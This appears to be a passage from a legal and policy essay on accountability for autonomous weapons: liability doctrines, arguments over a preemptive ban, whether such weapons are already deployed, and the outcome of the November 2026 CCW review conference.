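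The second doctrine is accessory liability, which treats the software as a "digital co-perpetrator". Scharf and Bazzy model it on the International Criminal Court's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese rebel who helped arm the fighters who attacked a village. The court convicted him as an accessory because he knowingly made a significant contribution to the group's crimes. They would apply similar reasoning to people who knowingly supply or rely on software that makes unlawful attacks more likely.

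This works best when the people in charge know the error rate. According to reports that Scharf and Bazzy cite, Lavender at first marked as many as 37,000 men and was wrong up to 10% of the time, which would mean up to 3,700 mistakes. A commander who knew this and still allowed the 20-second reviews could hardly claim to be surprised by the mistakes.

The cruise ship is a much harder case for them. Katanga helped people who meant to commit crimes, whereas the marine weapon has no purpose that anyone could share. Command responsibility has the same difficulty. It requires a crime by a subordinate, and Scharf and Bazzy accept that AI lacks intent, so the software could not commit one even if it counted as a subordinate. Judges would have to drop the requirement of a subordinate's crime and punish the commander's own carelessness, which is a larger change than adapting an old rule.

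### What a standard of care could change

A standard of care can support criminal convictions only if the law punishes negligence, as some law already does. Crootof notes that Azerbaijan and the Netherlands allow prosecutions for negligent war crimes, and that American military law punishes some careless killings. She opposes extending this to war crimes in general, because fatal accidents are so common in war that every commander would become a criminal. That prediction assumes that ordinary carelessness would be enough for a conviction. A rule limited to gross failures, such as launching an untested weapon, would catch far fewer people, although many of them would already count as reckless.

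Kastan's idea of a written standard would be better used to help prove recklessness, which does not require changing the definition of war crimes. If the manual forbids launching the marine weapon within 50 miles of a passenger route, and an officer reads the rule and ignores it, he can't easily claim that he was unaware of the danger. The same applies to a developer who approves a weapon after skipping a required test. Without such rules, each could claim that nobody knew what proper care involved.

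A standard of care would narrow the accountability gap without closing it. It would help hold people responsible if they ignored known precautions, and civil courts could also use it against those who were merely careless. When everyone has met the standard and the weapon still kills unlawfully, nobody is at fault, and a stricter standard would only change how often that happens. State compensation is the more promising answer for those deaths, provided that states agree to pay without proof of fault.

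The negligence laws that Crootof lists are general and do not specify how carefully anyone must test or use an autonomous weapon. *Koohi* counts against Kastan's solution because the court held that no duty of reasonable care exists in such cases. Scharf and Bazzy are still asking judges to adopt their proposal, and they cite no ruling that treats software as a subordinate or an accomplice.

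## Whether to ban the weapons before they can be used lawfully

Kastan called a ban at this stage unnecessary because it would only forbid what was already illegal. In his view, autonomous weapons did not yet meet the requirements of the law of war, so no army could lawfully deploy them "until technology matures a great deal further" (p. 64, quoted in Rogers). Military lawyers check every new weapon (p. 56), so they should stop any that is not ready. Schmitt gave Human Rights Watch much the same answer in 2013.

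This works only if states review their weapons honestly, if a review can reveal how such a weapon will behave, and if states wait for the result. Rogers quotes nothing from Kastan to defend these assumptions, and each is open to doubt. The lawyers who review a weapon work for the government that wants it, and no outside body checks their conclusions. They can test a rifle on a firing range, but to test a machine that will search a town for targets, they would have to anticipate the town's streets, the weather and the enemy's attempts to deceive it. A software update could then make their findings obsolete. A government that is losing a war may also use the weapon before the review is finished.

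Kastan's exception for battlefields where nobody expects civilians (p. 61) creates a further problem. Because the weapons would not be illegal everywhere, a reviewer could approve one for use in the desert. Once the army owned it, only its commanders' judgement would stop them from using it in a city.

### The case for acting early

Human Rights Watch wanted a treaty and national laws against developing, producing and using the weapons. A ban on development would take effect much earlier than the rules on attacks, which apply only when somebody fights. That may be many years after a government has paid for the research.

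Rogers argues that limits may be much harder to impose once armed forces have built the weapons and "incorporated" them into their arsenals and strategic plans. By then, a government that accepts a ban has to scrap equipment and rewrite war plans, rather than just give up an option. Rogers also expected arms makers to lobby Congress with promises of jobs.

History gives this argument mixed support. Rogers points out that states restricted chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and landmines only after the weapons existed, and often after armies had used them. This shows that governments rarely act in advance, but can still act later, after people have been killed. They did act early on blinding lasers, which a 1995 protocol banned before armies had used them widely. But blinding lasers were easier to give up, because armies could still shoot their enemies without them. An army that gives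 up autonomous weapons loses the speed that made them attractive.

The ban Rogers proposes is also conditional. It would start with an American law, because treaties take a long time to negotiate and are harder to enforce. But Rogers expects Congress to repeal the law if rival powers build the weapons on a large scale. So the law would bind the United States only while its rivals held back, which is hard to ensure without a treaty.

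Some reasons for a ban do not depend on whether the weapons can obey the law of war. Rogers and Human Rights Watch feared that leaders would go to war more readily if their own soldiers were not at risk. They also feared that autocrats would use the machines against their own people, because machines would not refuse to fire on a crowd the way human troops sometimes do. Kastan replies that existing law already keeps immature weapons off the battlefield, but this does not address either fear, because even a weapon that never mistook a civilian for a combatant could be used in both ways.

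It also does not answer the moral objection of the International Committee of the Red Cross, the guardian of the Geneva Conventions. In NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), its legal adviser Georgia Hinds objects to an algorithm making life-and-death decisions and says that this is "not something that you can fix with better technology". If she is right, no amount of waiting will make the machines ready.

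Opponents also worried that the weapons would spread. Kastan replied that technological hurdles might prevent all but advanced states from getting them (p. 63). That reply looks weaker in 2026. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for controls, told NPR that some autonomous weapons are easy to buy or even build, including for criminal groups. Such groups do not conduct weapons reviews and would not obey a treaty, though a ban on production could make the better models harder to get.

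Rogers cites Kastan in the case for the weapons, on their speed and the reviews they must pass, and in the case against them, on their inability to recognise civilians and the lack of reliable fail-safes. Without such fail-safes, one of the main ways to stop a malfunctioning unmanned weapon was to shoot it down (p. 59). Rogers and Kastan mostly agree about the machines but disagree about whether armed forces can be trusted to wait for better ones.

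### Between a ban and no new rules

Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, proposed a middle course in a paper that Opinio Juris announced in *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (2012). They thought the debate focused too much on an imagined robot soldier and too little on the small advances engineers were already making. Because automation arrives gradually, they wanted regulation to develop gradually too.

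Suppose, for example, that a ship's gun at first fires only at missiles a sailor has marked. A later version fires at any incoming missile, and the one after that also fires at small boats. Each change looks minor, but the last one puts fishermen at risk. A regulator who reviewed every version could reject the one that fires at boats, whereas a lawyer waiting for a "fully autonomous" gun might never find the right moment to object.

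This fits the way the technology develops better than Kastan's picture of weapons that are unlawful until they mature. But a series of small approvals could lead to a weapon that nobody would have approved at the start. To prevent that, somebody still has to refuse a step, and without new institutions that job would fall to the same military lawyers Kastan relied on.

In April 2013 Christof Heyns, a United Nations special rapporteur, instead recommended a moratorium on testing and deploying the weapons until states had agreed on rules for them. Kastan's approach lets each state decide for itself when its weapons are good enough, whereas a moratorium would require states to decide together. That would address dishonest reviews and early deployment, but a few reluctant governments could prolong the moratorium indefinitely.

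### Whether the weapons already exist

All these proposals are based on the assumption that there is still time to act before autonomous weapons are in use. Crootof argued in 2015, contrary to a nearly universal consensus, that states had already added such weapons to their armed forces and were using them with little criticism.

Much of this disagreement is about how to define autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch knew in 2012 that many countries had defences that responded automatically to incoming munitions, but it classed them as precursors to fully autonomous weapons. Rogers thought that fully autonomous weapons probably did not exist yet, but noted that South Korean sentry robots and Israeli patrol vehicles might have an automatic mode. The two countries' armies officially kept these machines under human supervision. A supervised sentry robot with a working automatic mode would count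 as an autonomous weapon under Crootof's definition.

If Crootof's definition is right, Kastan was wrong to say that nobody could lawfully deploy autonomous weapons, since navies had done so for years without much protest. His broader view still holds, because allowing weapons that shoot down missiles did not mean that existing law also allowed machines that hunt people in cities. Her claim is a bigger problem for supporters of a complete ban, who would have to persuade navies to give up a defence that works or write a definition that exempts it.

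In November 2026 NPR reported that semi-autonomous drones were killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza, but that humans remained in control, though very remotely. It cited UN figures that attributed 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan that year to drones. Those figures measure the damage drones do and don't show that armies have let machines choose human targets.

The evidence for autonomous attacks is thinner. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports activists' claims that drones able to strike independently had been deployed in a few instances, though not widely. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports campaigners' claims that armies have tested or used such weapons in Ukraine and Gaza. These claims come from people who want a treaty, and they do not document an attack in which nobody approved the target.

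An autonomous attack would be hard to confirm. Suppose a pilot picks out a truck, jamming cuts the radio link, and the drone's software follows the truck and hits it. The Pentagon would call that drone semi-autonomous because a person selected the target. If the software loses the truck and picks another one to hit, the attack is autonomous. The wreckage might look the same in both cases, and the army that launched the drone holds the records that would show which happened.

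Human-approved drone attacks are common. Autonomous attacks on people are plausible but poorly documented, so it is unclear whether states have waited, as Kastan assumed they would. The difficulty of finding out weakens his argument, because a legal prohibition does little if outsiders can't tell when someone has violated it.

### The review conference of November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, or CCW, a 1980 treaty with 128 member countries. Separate protocols to the treaty set rules for particular weapons. The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

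In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a protocol on autonomous weapons. Their plan allowed 25 days of talks in 2027 and required a draft by the end (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). It did not specify what the protocol would prohibit. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a group that advocates a treaty.

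Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, then proposed a slower timetable, with a draft due in 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Such a resolution needs only a majority, but a CCW protocol needs everyone's consent.

The CCW's five-yearly review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Supporters of controls called it the last best chance to agree on rules, according to NPR's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries in favour of a binding agreement, as reported in its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The Red Cross, backed by the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and Pope Leo XIV, wanted binding rules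 drafted within a year.

Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and resisted formal negotiations all week. The United States proposed five years of talks about optional guidelines. Stanciuc cites a Politico report in which two EU diplomats said that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol.

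Supporters of a treaty made repeated concessions on the last night. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a draft at about two in the morning still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that countries such as Ireland and Austria had softened their positions because they feared leaving with nothing.

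Negotiators announced at 4:30 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November, that the members will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons and that a group of government experts will report back in 2028. The decision creates no new rules and doesn't say whether the instrument will be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see it as either a success or a disappointment. For supporters of a treaty it was mostly a disappointment, since Russia or the United States can still veto binding rules in 2028.

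The general rules of distinction and proportionality still apply to every attack, and Hinds said in an NPR report that the commander remains responsible for using force lawfully. The same report concluded that weapons able to make life-and-death decisions would stay unregulated for at least two more years, which is true only in the sense that they would have no rules written specially for them. Kastan claimed that the general rules are enough for now, and a failure to agree on new ones does not refute that claim.

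The failure does not show that Kastan was right either. Some of the draft language resembled his position, since it would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". But states can prefer existing law for reasons other than his. Kastan relied on it to keep immature weapons out of use, while ABC News reports that Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop such weapons. Existing law gives them that freedom because it does not prohibit the development that Human Rights Watch wanted to stop.

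Rogers's warning about arsenals fits the outcome better, since the most determined opposition came from countries that are building the weapons. But the conference doesn't test the warning well, because it decides by consensus. Russia or the United States could also have blocked a treaty in 2013, when there was much less to give up.

Løvold thinks governments serious about a treaty will now have to negotiate it elsewhere. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did that in 1997. Most states joined their treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not. If the same three stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, their own weapons reviews and the general law of war would remain the main legal limits on what they deploy.
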